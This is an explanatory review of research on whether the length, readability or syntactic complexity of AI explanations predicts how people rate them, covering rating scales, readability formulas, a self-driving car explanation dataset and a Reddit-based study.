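# Does the length or linguistic complexity of an AI explanation predict how good people judge it to be?

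## What is rated, and how length and complexity are counted

Explainable AI is the study of how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. One of the easiest ways to test an explanation is to ask people how good it is. Their answers measure perceived quality, which is how good people judge an explanation to be, whether or not it is correct or useful. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether longer or more complex explanations get better ratings, partly because they asked people to rate different things and counted different properties of the text. Length is the easiest of these properties to count.

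### What counts as an explanation

The rule list is the oldest kind of explanation here. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, include rule-based systems such as the medical program Mycin among the AI approaches relevant to explanation, though they focus mainly on neural networks. An invented rule might read "if the patient has a fever and a cough, recommend medicine A". The reader finds the rule that fits the case and reads off the output. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) names several things that could make such a list hard to follow: the number of lines, how "and" and "or" combine the terms, how often a term recurs, and whether a term stands for an intermediate concept. Lines are a more natural unit of length for such a list than words.

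Other explanations are ordinary prose, written by a person or a program, about something a machine did, such as "the car stopped because pedestrians were crossing". A chatbot's explanation is also prose, but the chatbot gives it with its own answer, as the reasons for that answer. Those reasons are faithful if they accurately describe the process that produced the answer. A reader's rating cannot show whether they are, because the reader sees only the text.

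Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers how a system works in general, and a local one covers a single decision. A survey item about "how the tool works" suits global explanations but needs rewording for local ones.

### The questions people answer

A common instrument is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues developed for DARPA's explainable-AI programme and presented in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI system", and users rate it after working with the system. They separate satisfaction from goodness, which independent judges assess with a yes-or-no checklist before any user has worked with the system.

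The scale has eight statements. Users say how far they agree, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"), that the explanation

- lets them understand how the tool works,
- is satisfying,
- has sufficient detail,
- seems complete,
- tells them how to use the tool,
- is useful to their goals,
- shows them how accurate the tool is, and
- lets them judge when to trust it and when not to.

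The draft scale had a ninth statement, that the explanation "contains irrelevant details". Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement was essential to measuring satisfaction, and many found this one confusing. It was also the only statement for which agreement counted against the explanation. The final scale omits it, so no item directly penalises padding, meaning words that add length but explain nothing. Readers who find a padded explanation tiresome can still rate it as unsatisfying, but the extra text could plausibly raise its marks on the items about detail and completeness.

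Researchers adapt the wording freely. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has the eight statements refer to "the trained model", and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) translates them into German. Other studies use only a few of the statements or write their own. The table gives typical wordings from *Features of Explainability* (2022), which applies the scale to an app; *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a study of rule lists; and *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025). The wording in the last row is invented.

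| What people rate | Typical wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "The explanation of how the app works is satisfying." | *Features of Explainability* |
| Sufficient detail | "The explanation of how the app works has sufficient detail." | *Features of Explainability* |
| Completeness | "This explanation of how the app works seems complete." | *Features of Explainability* |
| Help in deciding when to trust | "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the app." | *Features of Explainability* |
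| Trust in the tool | "I am confident in the app. I feel that it works well." | *Features of Explainability* |
| Ease of use | 1 = "very easy to use", 5 = "very hard to use" | *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* |
| Perceived complexity | −2 = "too simple", 0 = ideal, +2 = "too complex" | *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* |
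| Confidence that an answer is right | "How likely is it that this answer is correct?" (0 to 100%) | Invented |

These are different judgments. Someone can find an explanation complete but not trust the app, or be confident in a chatbot generally but doubt a particular answer. Researchers who know the right answer can check whether someone's confidence in a particular answer was justified, which they can't do for the other ratings. Perceived complexity is how complex people say an explanation is, not a measure calculated from its text. On the scale in the table, the best score for it is in the middle.

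Two papers can both report an effect on "satisfaction" after asking questions with almost nothing in common. The word can mean agreement with one statement or the average of all eight. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) uses a similar list but focuses more narrowly on the feeling of satisfaction. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) defines quality as the extent to which a person's needs for explanation "are satisfied", which is closer to whether the explanation served its purpose. The ease-of-use rating in the table is called "subjective satisfaction" in its own study, although a higher number there means a harder explanation.

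### Counts of length

The simplest measures count characters, words and sentences, but even these need rules. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch says to count a contraction, a hyphenated word or a figure as one word, and a sentence that continues through bullet points as one sentence. A program that ends a sentence at every line break would score a chatbot's bulleted answer quite differently.

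A token is a unit of text, roughly a word or punctuation mark in language analysis but often a piece of a word in a language model, so token counts from the two settings are not interchangeable. The number of unique word forms shows how varied the vocabulary is. Some researchers count unique lemmas (dictionary forms) instead, so that "brake" and "braked" count as one. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) counted the characters, tokens, unique lemmas and sentences in each explanation and computed a measure of syntax, then reported their analyses by token count.

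Word frequency is how often a word occurs in a large body of text. An analyst looks up each word of an explanation and takes the average or median frequency. Rare words are presumably harder, whatever their length.

### Readability formulas

A readability formula turns sentence length and word length into a score of how hard a text is to read. Flesch developed the best-known one in the 1940s:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

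Higher scores mean easier text. Flesch describes a scale from 0 (practically unreadable) to 100 (extremely easy), but texts can fall outside it, and he scores the US Internal Revenue Code at minus 6. He sets the minimum for plain English at 60. He reasons that longer sentences take more mental work because readers hold a sentence's ideas in suspense until it ends, and that long words take more work because they tend to have prefixes and suffixes, each of which adds something to process.

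The second formula gives a US school grade, so higher means harder:

Grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level formula comes from *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975). The researchers tested 531 US Navy enlisted personnel on 18 passages from training manuals, blanking out every fifth word and having the sailors fill the gaps. They assigned each passage the grade level at which half the people reading at that level got at least 35% of the gaps right. They then used regression to find the weights for sentence length and word length that best predicted those grades.

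Their passages averaged 170 words. Many AI explanations are two or three sentences long, and *CANVAS* (2026), a study of AI-written captions for artworks, warns that Reading Ease is coarse for texts that short. Scores also depend on the syllable counter. When the researchers recomputed their 150 scores with their archived script, 18 changed, one by 6.72 points, because of how the software split words at apostrophes.

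Both formulas use averages and have no term for total length, so a hundred-sentence text can get the same score as a one-sentence text.

### Dependency distance

Neither Flesch formula takes account of word order. Dependency distance does. In dependency grammar every word in a sentence except one, the root, attaches to another word, its head: "the" attaches to "car", and "car" attaches to "braked". As Wang and Yu (2025), in *The Distribution of Dependency Distance and Hierarchical Distance in Contemporary Written Japanese*, explain, linguists measure the gap in two ways. One convention counts the words in between, so that neighbours are at distance 0. The other subtracts one word's position from the other's, so that neighbours are at distance 1. For a sentence of n words, which has n − 1 links,

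mean dependency distance = (sum of all the distances) ÷ (n − 1)

Psycholinguists are interested in the mean distance between linked words because, according to one influential theory, linking two words takes a reader more effort the further apart they are. But Wang and Yu found that this mean rises with sentence length, so a difference between two texts may only reflect that one has longer sentences.

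### One explanation written four ways

Suppose a self-driving car brakes, and someone explains why. All four of these invented versions give the same reason.

- **Brief:** "A ball rolled into the road. The car braked because a child might follow it."
- **Padded:** "A ball rolled into the road. The car braked because a child might follow it. That is why the car did what it did. It had a reason to brake."
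- **Joined:** "The car braked because a child might follow a ball that rolled into the road."
- **Nested:** "The car, because a child might follow a ball that rolled into the road, braked."

| Measure | Brief | Padded | Joined | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters (letters only) | 60 | 106 | 62 | 62 |
| Words | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Tokens (words and punctuation) | 17 | 34 | 16 | 18 |
| Unique word forms | 13 | 22 | 13 | 13 |
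| Sentences | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Syllables | 18 | 34 | 18 | 18 |
| Reading Ease | 97.7 | 103.3 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| Grade level | 1.5 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Mean dependency distance | 1.69 | 1.73 | 1.79 | 2.86 |

The brief version has 15 words in 2 sentences, or 7.5 words per sentence, and 18 syllables, or 1.2 per word. Its Reading Ease is therefore 206.835 − 7.61 − 101.52, or 97.7. The dependency figures treat neighbouring words as distance 1, leave out punctuation, attach each preposition to its verb, and pool the links from all the sentences in a version. Other grammatical conventions would change these figures slightly.

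The padded version is much the longest in characters, words and tokens, which all count the same material. The Flesch formulas rank it as the easiest of the four because the padding consists of short words in short sentences, which leaves the average sentence at 7.5 words and shortens the average word. Whether a researcher would call this version the most complex or the simplest therefore depends on whether they measured complexity by word count or by Reading Ease.

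The joined and nested versions contain the same fifteen words in the same order, except that "braked" moves from third place to last. Both Flesch scores and every count in the table stay the same, apart from the token count, which differs by two commas. Even so, most readers will stumble over only the nested version. Mean dependency distance rises from 1.79 to 2.86, mainly because "car" is now thirteen positions from its verb instead of one. Sentence length cannot explain the rise, because both versions have fifteen words.

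Vocabulary alone can also change a score. Replacing "braked" with "decelerated" in the brief version lowers Reading Ease from 97.7 to 75.1, while the word count stays at 15. That drop is about three times the one from turning two sentences into one, which illustrates how much a single word can affect the formula on short texts. The formulas can also treat a difficult word as easy. "Yaw" counts as easy in both because it has one syllable, but a measure of word frequency would mark it as rare.

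### Correlation, experiment and control

Researchers have two main ways to test whether any of these counts goes with better ratings. The first is to collect existing explanations, count their words, have people rate them, and see whether the longer ones score higher. This gives a correlation based on realistic text, but explanations that differ in length nearly always differ in other ways too.

To test whether their scale could tell good explanations from bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues used "good" and "bad" explanations of the same devices. The good explanation of how a phone gives directions has about 100 words and covers satellites, traffic and real-time tracking. The bad one has about 40 words and attributes the phone's success to its "really accurate maps". If people prefer the good explanation, the reason could be its length, accuracy or detail, and the comparison cannot separate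 these. That was not a problem for testing the scale, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of length.

The alternative is an experiment in which the researcher writes a short and a long version of the same explanation and randomly assigns readers to one of them. Because the two groups of readers differ only by chance, a reliable difference in ratings comes from the change to the text. The meaning of that difference depends on what the researcher added. Extra causes or steps change the content as well as the length. Padding adds length without changing the reasons, so higher ratings for a padded version are fairly direct evidence of length bias, a preference for longer text that its quality doesn't explain.

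With existing explanations, researchers try to get closer to this by controlling for other features: estimating the effect of one feature while holding another statistically constant. Take four invented explanations. Two mention one cause, have 15 and 25 words, and both get a rating of 3. The other two mention three causes, have 55 and 65 words, and both get a 4. Across all four, the correlation between length and rating is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Yet among explanations with the same number of causes, ten extra words make no difference at all. A regression that includes both features, in the form

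rating = baseline + a × (number of words) + b × (number of causes)

gives a = 0 and b = 0.5. The whole apparent effect of length belonged to the causes. Studies in which each person rates several explanations often add a separate baseline for every rater as well, so that a few generous people do not distort the result.

A regression can control only for features that somebody measured. If the longer explanations also came from better writers, and nobody recorded writing quality, the estimated effect of length will include some of the effect of writing quality. A regression can also control for too much. If people like long explanations because length makes them seem detailed, a regression that holds ratings of "sufficient detail" constant will show little or no effect of length, even though length led people to rate the explanations higher.

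## Explanations of a self-driving car: longer ones are rated better

Gyevnar and colleagues collected nearly a thousand explanations of what a car did in traffic, measured the length and syntax of each, and had several hundred people rate them. Longer explanations got higher ratings, whichever measure they used. But the researchers didn't deliberately vary length, so its effect can't be separated from everything else that makes one person's explanation better than another's.

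### Writers and raters

The explanations came from 54 people in the United States. Each watched seven of 14 short animations, seen from above, in which a blue car did something that needed explaining. In one, it brakes hard when a ball rolls out from behind a truck. In another, it enters a roundabout early because an oncoming vehicle has moved to the outer lane. The writers knew where the blue car was heading. After each animation, they filled in four text boxes, each with a different prompt. Half read about a "self-driving car" and the other half about a "car". This wording had no detectable effect on how good other people later thought the explanations were (p = .44).

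The researchers removed answers such as "I don't know", which left 1,347 texts, and corrected the spelling. They set aside 361 texts that only described the car's actions, because the prompt for those texts had not asked for causes, and kept the other 986 for rating.

A separate group of 382 people rated the explanations. They first worked through a practice scene that taught them what a cause is and what kinds of explanation there are, and anyone who couldn't answer three questions about this in two tries had to leave. Each rater then watched one scene, without learning the car's destination, and judged 13 explanations of it. Each explanation received five to seven sets of ratings, for a total of 5,222. Thirteen each from 382 people would make 4,966, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The explanations and ratings form a public dataset called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous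 Driving Decisions).

### Three ratings averaged into one

Raters rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that an explanation was satisfying, had sufficient detail, seemed complete, and let them judge when to trust the car. These are four of the eight statements in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, reworded to be about why the car behaved as it did.

The ratings of satisfaction, detail and completeness were highly correlated (.82 to .84), so Gyevnar and colleagues averaged them into one score, which they call quality. Analysing each rating separately would mostly produce the same result three times, and the average is less noisy than any single rating. The trust rating correlated less closely with the others (.62 to .65), and they kept it separate.

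Two ratings that correlate at .84 share about 70% of their variation (.84 squared), so they can still differ. Raters also answered the statements one after another about a text they had just read, which by itself encourages similar answers. Two of the three ratings in the average are detail and completeness, which extra text could most easily raise. The length result is available only for the average, so it doesn't show whether satisfaction rose with length as much as detail did.

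### Every measure pointed the same way

The researchers counted the characters, tokens, sentences and unique lemmas in each explanation and measured its average dependency distance. They computed the counts for the whole explanation and per sentence.

They then related the measures to quality using linear mixed models, which are regressions that, in this case, give each scene, prompt and participant a separate baseline. Every measure had a positive effect on quality, each with p below .001. If a measure were unrelated to quality, a slope at least that steep would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

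The paper doesn't report how many points ratings rose for a given increase in length. Its plot of quality against word count marks the horizontal axis at 3, 9, 30 and 90 words, which suggests a logarithmic scale. A straight line on such a scale means that going from 10 to 30 words raises ratings about as much as going from 30 to 90, so each additional word adds less than the one before. The plot also shows that the explanations were short, so the data provide no evidence about explanations of several hundred words.

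Gyevnar and colleagues reported the rest of their results by token count because the choice of measure hardly changed them. All five measures had p-values below .001, but passing the same threshold doesn't show that they predict quality equally well, or that dependency distance adds nothing to a plain count. The researchers did not publish the comparisons needed to rank the measures, either of coefficients on a common scale or of how well a model with only tokens fits against a model with only dependency distance.

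Even with those numbers, the ranking would be hard to interpret. Character and token counts measure nearly the same thing, so their results could hardly differ. Dependency distance tends to rise with sentence length, as Wang and Yu found in Japanese, so its positive effect may come from longer sentences rather than more complex ones. A model with both measures could separate the two. All five measures tend to rise when somebody writes more, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent tests. The researchers did not compute a readability formula, and such formulas failed to predict quality in a study of explanations from Reddit.

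### Explanatory modes

The four prompts correspond to types of explanation, which Gyevnar and colleagues call explanatory modes. The examples below are for a car that stops at a crossing.

| Mode | Refers to | Prompt, in short | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological | Goals, intentions or purposes | Why did the car do this and not something else to reach its goal? | "It stopped to let the pedestrians cross." |
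| Mechanistic | Earlier events or conditions that produced the action | How did the scene influence the car? | "It stopped because pedestrians were crossing." |
| Counterfactual | How things could have gone differently | What changes to the scene would make the car act differently? | "With no pedestrians, it would not have stopped." |
| Descriptive | Only what happened | What did the car do? | "It turned right and then stopped." |

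Raters judged that 719 of the 986 explanations (73%) contained at least two of the modes. Even among the purely descriptive answers, 38% included a phrase of purpose such as "wait to" or "in order to".

Answers to the counterfactual prompt were the longest, at 24.61 words on average, and had the greatest dependency distance, probably because "if this had been different, that would have happened" needs two clauses. They were also rated the worst. Mechanistic answers scored .10 higher than counterfactual ones (95% confidence interval .05 to .14), and teleological answers scored .09 higher (.05 to .13). These differences are small, whether they are in scale points or standard deviations, but they remained when the researchers controlled for length and for each of the other measures.

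Within each of the three modes, longer explanations tend to be rated higher, but the mode with the longest explanations is rated lowest.

Length also helped counterfactual answers less than it helped the others. Statisticians call this an interaction, and in simplified form the model is

quality = baseline + a × words + b × M + c × (words × M)

where M is 0 for a counterfactual answer and 1 for a mechanistic or teleological one. Each extra word is then worth a in a counterfactual answer and a + c in the others. The researchers found that c was positive (p < .001), though they give no values for a or c. Very short answers got poor ratings whatever the prompt, and the gap between the modes opened up as the answers got longer.

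People liked the counterfactual answers less, although earlier work gave reason to expect the opposite. The psychologists Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne had found that people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations of a simple program that decided whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that a car in traffic is complex enough for people to think of it as an agent with aims, and that they then expect an explanation to mention those aims.

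The low ratings of the counterfactual answers may partly reflect a mismatch between the instructions given to writers and raters. Raters judged every text as an explanation of "why the self-driving car behaved as it did", but the counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, and added that the new actions need not be good ones. One writer replied that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the people walking. This answered the prompt but did little to explain why the car stopped, and raters gave it 2.13. The mismatch could also explain why extra words raised the ratings of these answers less, since a longer answer to a different question adds little to the explanation raters were looking for.

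### References to the car's goals predicted quality best

Before rating quality, raters scored how much each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, to the actions of other road users, and to the road layout or traffic laws. They also counted the causes it mentioned. All of these features predicted the quality ratings, and references to goals predicted them best.

The evidence for "best" comes from the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score for comparing models fitted to the same data:

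AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities that the model estimates, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed ratings are under the fitted model. Lower scores are better. A better fit lowers the score and each additional quantity raises it by 2, so adding a predictor helps only if the improvement in fit outweighs this penalty. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

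Gyevnar and colleagues started from a model with all the features, removed one at a time, and looked at how bad the fit became.

| Feature left out | AIC, predicting quality | AIC, predicting trust |
|---|---|---|
| The car's goals, desires or intentions | 14,262 | 14,712 |
| Road layout or traffic laws | 14,139 | 14,633 |
| Actions of other road users | 14,108 | 14,577 |

Each of these three models lacks one feature, so they have the same penalty for complexity and their scores differ only because of fit. Leaving out goals gives an AIC 123 higher than leaving out the road layout, and analysts usually treat a gap of 10 as decisive. The paper doesn't report the AIC of the full model or of one without the number of causes, but goals also rank first in its plot of coefficients.

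References to goals were the best predictor of satisfaction among these features, but not a strong one. Their simple correlation with satisfaction was .31, which amounts to about a tenth of the variation. References to the road layout had a similar correlation, .32, and were weaker predictors only in the models that accounted for the other features and for differences between scenes and raters.

The study design also favored explanations that mentioned the car's goal. Only the writers knew where the car was going, so these explanations could give raters information they would otherwise have had to guess from the animation. Passengers in a real car usually know the destination, so the same explanations might be less useful to them.

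This comparison did not include word count, so the paper never directly tests length against references to goals, but its other AICs allow a tentative comparison. The model that predicted quality from word count had an AIC of 14,900, and the one that used only the prompt had an AIC of 15,070. If the researchers fitted all the models to the same ratings by the same method, word count predicted quality better than the prompt did, but worse than the raters' judgments of content, even without the judgment that predicted it best.

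That comparison is biased against length. The same person judged an explanation's content and, moments later, its quality, so a rater who liked it could score it high on both. Word count is also the same for everyone who reads a given explanation, so unlike the raters' separate judgments of its content, it can't account for any of the disagreement among the five or more people who rated it.

The researchers also used AIC to check whether the effects held across the 14 scenes. Allowing the effect of the prompts to vary by scene worsened the AIC from 15,060 to 15,070. Allowing the effect of word count to vary improved it slightly, from 14,908 to 14,900 (p = .003). The benefit of longer explanations therefore varied by scene, although the overall pattern was fairly stable.

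### Effort as a confound

Longer explanations may be rated better simply because people who write more are usually trying harder. Each writer had 28 text boxes to fill in, four for each of seven animations, and the median time for the whole session was about 27 minutes, which is less than a minute per answer, including the time spent watching. Some writers will have got tired or bored and written answers that were both short and vague. Raters who marked those answers down may have been reacting to the vagueness rather than the length.

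Gyevnar and colleagues accept this. They suggest that short explanations tend to be low-effort ones, and they used length and complexity as a proxy for effort when they checked whether laziness could explain the differences between prompts. Word count is therefore treated as a property of the text in one analysis and as a sign of the writer's effort in another. Both uses are reasonable, but we can't tell from the data whether raters responded to the length itself or to the effort behind it.

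The paper prints nine rated explanations of one scene, in which the car turns right at a corner with a blocked view and then stops for pedestrians. The table paraphrases them, but the word counts are for the original wording.

| Prompt | Content | Words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological | It was obeying the law and keeping the pedestrians safe | 20 | 4.80 |
| Teleological | This was the logical way to stay on the main road | 11 | 3.33 |
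| Teleological | It followed its directions | 5 | 2.06 |
| Mechanistic | Two pedestrians were waiting, and the turn was a tight one | 43 | 4.78 |
| Mechanistic | Road markings showed it had to turn right to stay on its road | 22 | 3.40 |
| Mechanistic | The zebra crossing had a bit of influence | 9 | 2.00 |
| Counterfactual | Without pedestrians it could have sped up and not stopped | 26 | 4.33 |
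| Counterfactual | It could have sped up and not waited, but might have caused an accident | 22 | 3.00 |
| Counterfactual | It could have kept going and perhaps hit people | 12 | 2.13 |

Under each prompt the longest explanation has the highest rating and the shortest has the lowest. But explanations of similar length can have very different ratings. The one about obeying the law has 20 words and scored 4.80, while the one about road markings has 22 and scored 3.40. The obvious difference is that the second never mentions the pedestrians, who are the reason the car stopped. The 43-word explanation did no better than the 20-word one. The 5-word answer leaves out nearly everything, which is enough to explain its low rating. The researchers picked these nine explanations as illustrations, and nine are too few to measure an effect, but they show how closely length and content are linked when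 people write freely.

If the longer explanations contained more of the reasons, raters were right to prefer them, and the result isn't evidence of length bias. Explanations in which raters counted more causes did tend to get higher quality ratings. The paper controls for length when estimating the effect of the prompts, but it doesn't report whether word count still predicts quality among explanations with the same number of causes and the same amount of reference to goals.

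The procedure may also have strengthened the link. Raters counted the causes in each explanation just before they judged whether it was complete. Someone who has just written down "1" is probably more likely to judge an explanation incomplete than someone who only read it, as a passenger would.

Comparing long and short explanations by the same writer would control for differences between careful and careless writers, but not for differences between a writer's first answer and their twenty-eighth. An experiment that changed only the length of an explanation would control for both.

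The length result is about quality, and the paper reports no effect of length on trust. It does report how trust varied with the features that raters judged and with the prompts, whose effects were weak (.04 for both mechanistic and teleological answers, with an interval that includes zero for teleological answers). Trust correlated well enough with quality that longer explanations may have scored higher on trust too, but this is a guess. Raters were also asked whether the explanation helped them decide when to trust the car, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted it.

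### Reanalysis and machine-written explanations

HEADD is public, so anyone could put word count, dependency distance, causes and references to goals into one regression. No such reanalysis appears to have been published. *X-Blocks* (2026), a linguistic study of driving explanations, uses a different collection of 16,392 explanations by trained annotators, and analyses only their texts. Anyone reanalysing HEADD should check which release they have, because *repositories & dataset*, a web page by HEADD co-creator Cheng Wang, describes a version with 1,308 explanations, of which 947 have ratings.

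It also appears that no one has repeated the study with people rating explanations written by a modern language model. The closest work is *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which is older than the main paper and shares its writers. It presents CEMA, a program that reruns a traffic scene about a hundred times with variations, identifies which features are associated with the car's action, and uses fixed grammatical rules to put the most important ones into a sentence. A typical answer in the paper's sample conversations is "It will decrease the time to goal."

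The researchers showed 200 people two of four scenes each, with ten explanations per scene drawn from a pool of five by CEMA and 25 by the human writers. People rated from 1 to 5 how well each one explained the car's actions. Overall, CEMA's explanations and the human ones were rated about equally (p = .21). For half of the raters, CEMA's explanations were marked in bold type. The paper reports that CEMA had a significant advantage when its explanations were not marked, but the coefficients in the appendix imply that it had an advantage when they were marked (3.31 against 3.15 for the human explanations) and none when they were not (3.09 against 3.10).

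Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues used only human explanations that had already scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for overall quality, which should have removed most of the low-effort ones, and deliberately covered a wide range of complexity. If longer explanations were still rated better within this group, the effort put into them would be a less likely reason. But the researchers did not analyse the ratings by length. They also tried generating explanations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, but gave up because its answers were inconsistent and it found the right causes in only two of the four scenes.

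In Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, five language models query a driving simulator before explaining what a car did. Another language model judges the explanations, so the scores don't directly measure what people prefer.

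## Explanations from Reddit: word count against readability formulas

Readability formulas ignore total length, so they can help separate the effect of an explanation's length from the effect of its difficulty, which the driving study could not do. In 2017, Jeffrey Zemla and three colleagues compared word count with two readability formulas, using explanations from Reddit. Word count predicted how good readers thought an explanation was, and the formulas did not. But the researchers had only 24 explanations, and most of the effect of word count disappeared when they controlled for how well written each one seemed.

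### The explanations and the ratings

The explanations came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers to difficult questions. The researchers chose eight popular questions about history, public health, law and social policy, and took three answers to each. They wanted answers that proposed different causes or evidence and that clearly varied in complexity, generality and reliance on experts, so the 24 answers are not a random sample of the forum's posts.

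The researchers recruited 240 people online and dropped five who failed an attention check. The other 235 each read one answer, so each answer had about ten raters. Raters judged on a 7-point scale whether the answer was a "good explanation", then rated 20 other attributes, such as whether it had gaps and whether an expert seemed to have written it. Quality here means only the "good explanation" rating, whereas the driving study's average also included ratings of detail and completeness.

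The researchers averaged the ratings of each answer and correlated the averages, allowing for differences between the eight questions. Fourteen of the 20 attributes predicted quality. The strongest predictors included internal coherence, or how well the parts of the explanation fit together (.82), and articulation, or how well the writer expressed it (.79).

They also computed six measures from the text to find out what made an answer seem articulate and whether the same features predicted quality.

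| Measure | Correlation with articulation | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | .64 | .60 |
| Grade level (Flesch-Kincaid) | .63 | below .31, not significant |
| Reading Ease (Flesch) | −.54 | below .31, not significant |
| Median word frequency | −.54 | below .31, not significant |
| Share of nouns | .54 | below .31, not significant |
| Average word length | .45 (p = .056) | below .31, not significant |

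People rated answers with rarer words and a higher grade level as better written, but not reliably as better explanations. Only word count was associated with both judgments. The researchers called this odd because the two judgments were so closely related.

Grade level can correlate only weakly with quality even though it correlates at .63 with articulation, and articulation correlates at .79 with quality. Those two figures are compatible with any correlation between grade level and quality from about .02 to .97. A low value implies that, among answers that seem equally articulate, those with a higher grade level tended to get lower quality ratings. Perhaps readers take long words and sentences as a sign of a skilled writer but also find them tiring.

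### Causes and words

A long answer might get good ratings because it gives more causes. To check this, the four researchers drew a diagram of each answer, with an arrow from every cause to its effect, and counted the root causes, the causes that the answer doesn't explain. For example, an answer might say, "Rents rose because jobs moved to the city, and because new rules slowed building, which left fewer flats." Its root causes are the jobs and the new rules. The slower building is also a cause, but the answer explains it by the new rules.

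The number of root causes predicted quality on its own (.64), slightly better than word count did. In a regression that included both, both remained significant, at .52 for words and .51 for root causes. Longer answers therefore got better ratings even among answers with the same number of root causes.

The average number of steps from a root cause to the event had almost no relation to quality (.08), although the researchers had expected longer chains of causes to leave fewer gaps. People did give lower ratings to answers that they thought had gaps (−.65), but the length of the chain did not predict whether they saw gaps.

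### What happened when articulation was added

The researchers then added rated articulation to the regression. The coefficient for word count fell from .52 to .26 and was no longer significant (p = .27). The coefficient for root causes fell to .43 (p = .08), and the one for articulation was .44 (p = .04).

The published correlations are enough to show why. For two predictors, here words and articulation, the standardised coefficients are

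words = (.60 − .79 × .64) ÷ (1 − .64²) = .094 ÷ .590 = .16

articulation = (.79 − .60 × .64) ÷ (1 − .64²) = .406 ÷ .590 = .69

In the first line, .60 is the correlation between word count and quality. The calculation subtracts .51, the correlation expected just because longer answers seem more articulate (.64) and more articulate answers seem better (.79). That leaves only .09. If two answers seem equally articulate and one is a standard deviation longer, the regression predicts that the longer one's quality rating will be only .16 standard deviations higher.

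The result of .16 differs from the researchers' .26 partly because their model also includes root causes. Their figure also appears to be a partial correlation, which is on a different scale. On that scale, .16 becomes .20. The calculation is approximate because it treats the published figures as ordinary correlations.

Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in rated quality that each measure accounts for. Word count alone accounts for 36% and articulation alone for 62%. Together they account for 64%, so word count adds only 2 percentage points to what is explained by how articulate an answer seems.

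Length may still have had an influence, because the regression would give the same results under either of two explanations. Skilled writers may both write more and explain better, in which case length is only a sign of their skill. Or readers may find an answer articulate partly because it is long, in which case controlling for articulateness removes part of length's effect.

The comparison also favours articulation over word count, because the same people rated quality and then articulation. A reader who had just called an answer good was probably inclined to call it well written too.

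### Why 24 explanations cannot settle it

With 24 items, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant at the 5% level. A readability formula with a true correlation of .30 would usually fail that test, even though .30 is close to the correlation between references to goals and satisfaction in the driving study.

With only 24 answers, a rough 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .60 runs from .26 to .81, and one for a correlation of .30 runs from −.12 to .63. These intervals overlap so much that the study can't establish that word count is a better predictor than grade level. It shows only that word count passed a threshold that grade level did not. The intervals are also a little too narrow, because they treat the answers as unrelated even though each question supplied three of them.

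The number of tests matters too. The researchers also applied a stricter threshold of .0025 to account for testing 20 rated attributes, and only six passed. Word count was not one of the 20, but its p-value of .003 would have narrowly missed that threshold. The regression with words, root causes and articulation is even weaker evidence, because it uses 24 averages to estimate the effects of three related predictors.

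In a much larger study published in 2023, Justin Sulik and colleagues had laypeople write and rate thousands of answers to "why" questions in several fields. The best predictor of satisfaction was either functional content (what something is for) or mechanistic content (how it works). This finding is about content, so it doesn't change the comparison between word count and readability formulas. It resembles the driving study, in which answers about the car's goals and answers about what had caused its action both did better than counterfactual ones.

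### Joining two explanations into one

Zemla and his colleagues knew that their 24 answers differed in many ways, so they ran an experiment. For each of six questions, such as why China's population was still growing after decades of the one-child policy, they put together two explanations, A and B, from material found online. The two gave different causal mechanisms but had roughly the same length, detail and number of mechanisms. A third version, AB, joined A and B.

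Ninety people each read one version per question, so 30 people saw each text. For all six questions, the joined version got higher quality ratings than the two separate ones taken together, and 75 of the 90 people gave the joined explanations a higher average rating than the separate ones.

A stricter test compares the joined version with whichever of its two halves people liked better. The joined version was significantly better for three questions, and the difference was nearly significant for a fourth (p = .07). For the other two, about plague and vaccines, there was no reliable difference (p = .3 and p = .77). Adding a second explanation to an already good one therefore helped in some cases and never made the rating worse.

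The versions differed in length as well as in the number of mechanisms, though the researchers describe the number of mechanisms as the only difference. If A and B are about equally long, AB is about twice as long as either. Readers also rated the joined versions as more detailed. The experiment shows that people prefer two explanations to one, but it can't show how much of this preference comes from the extra causes and how much from the extra text. A version of A padded to the length of AB would have separated the two effects.

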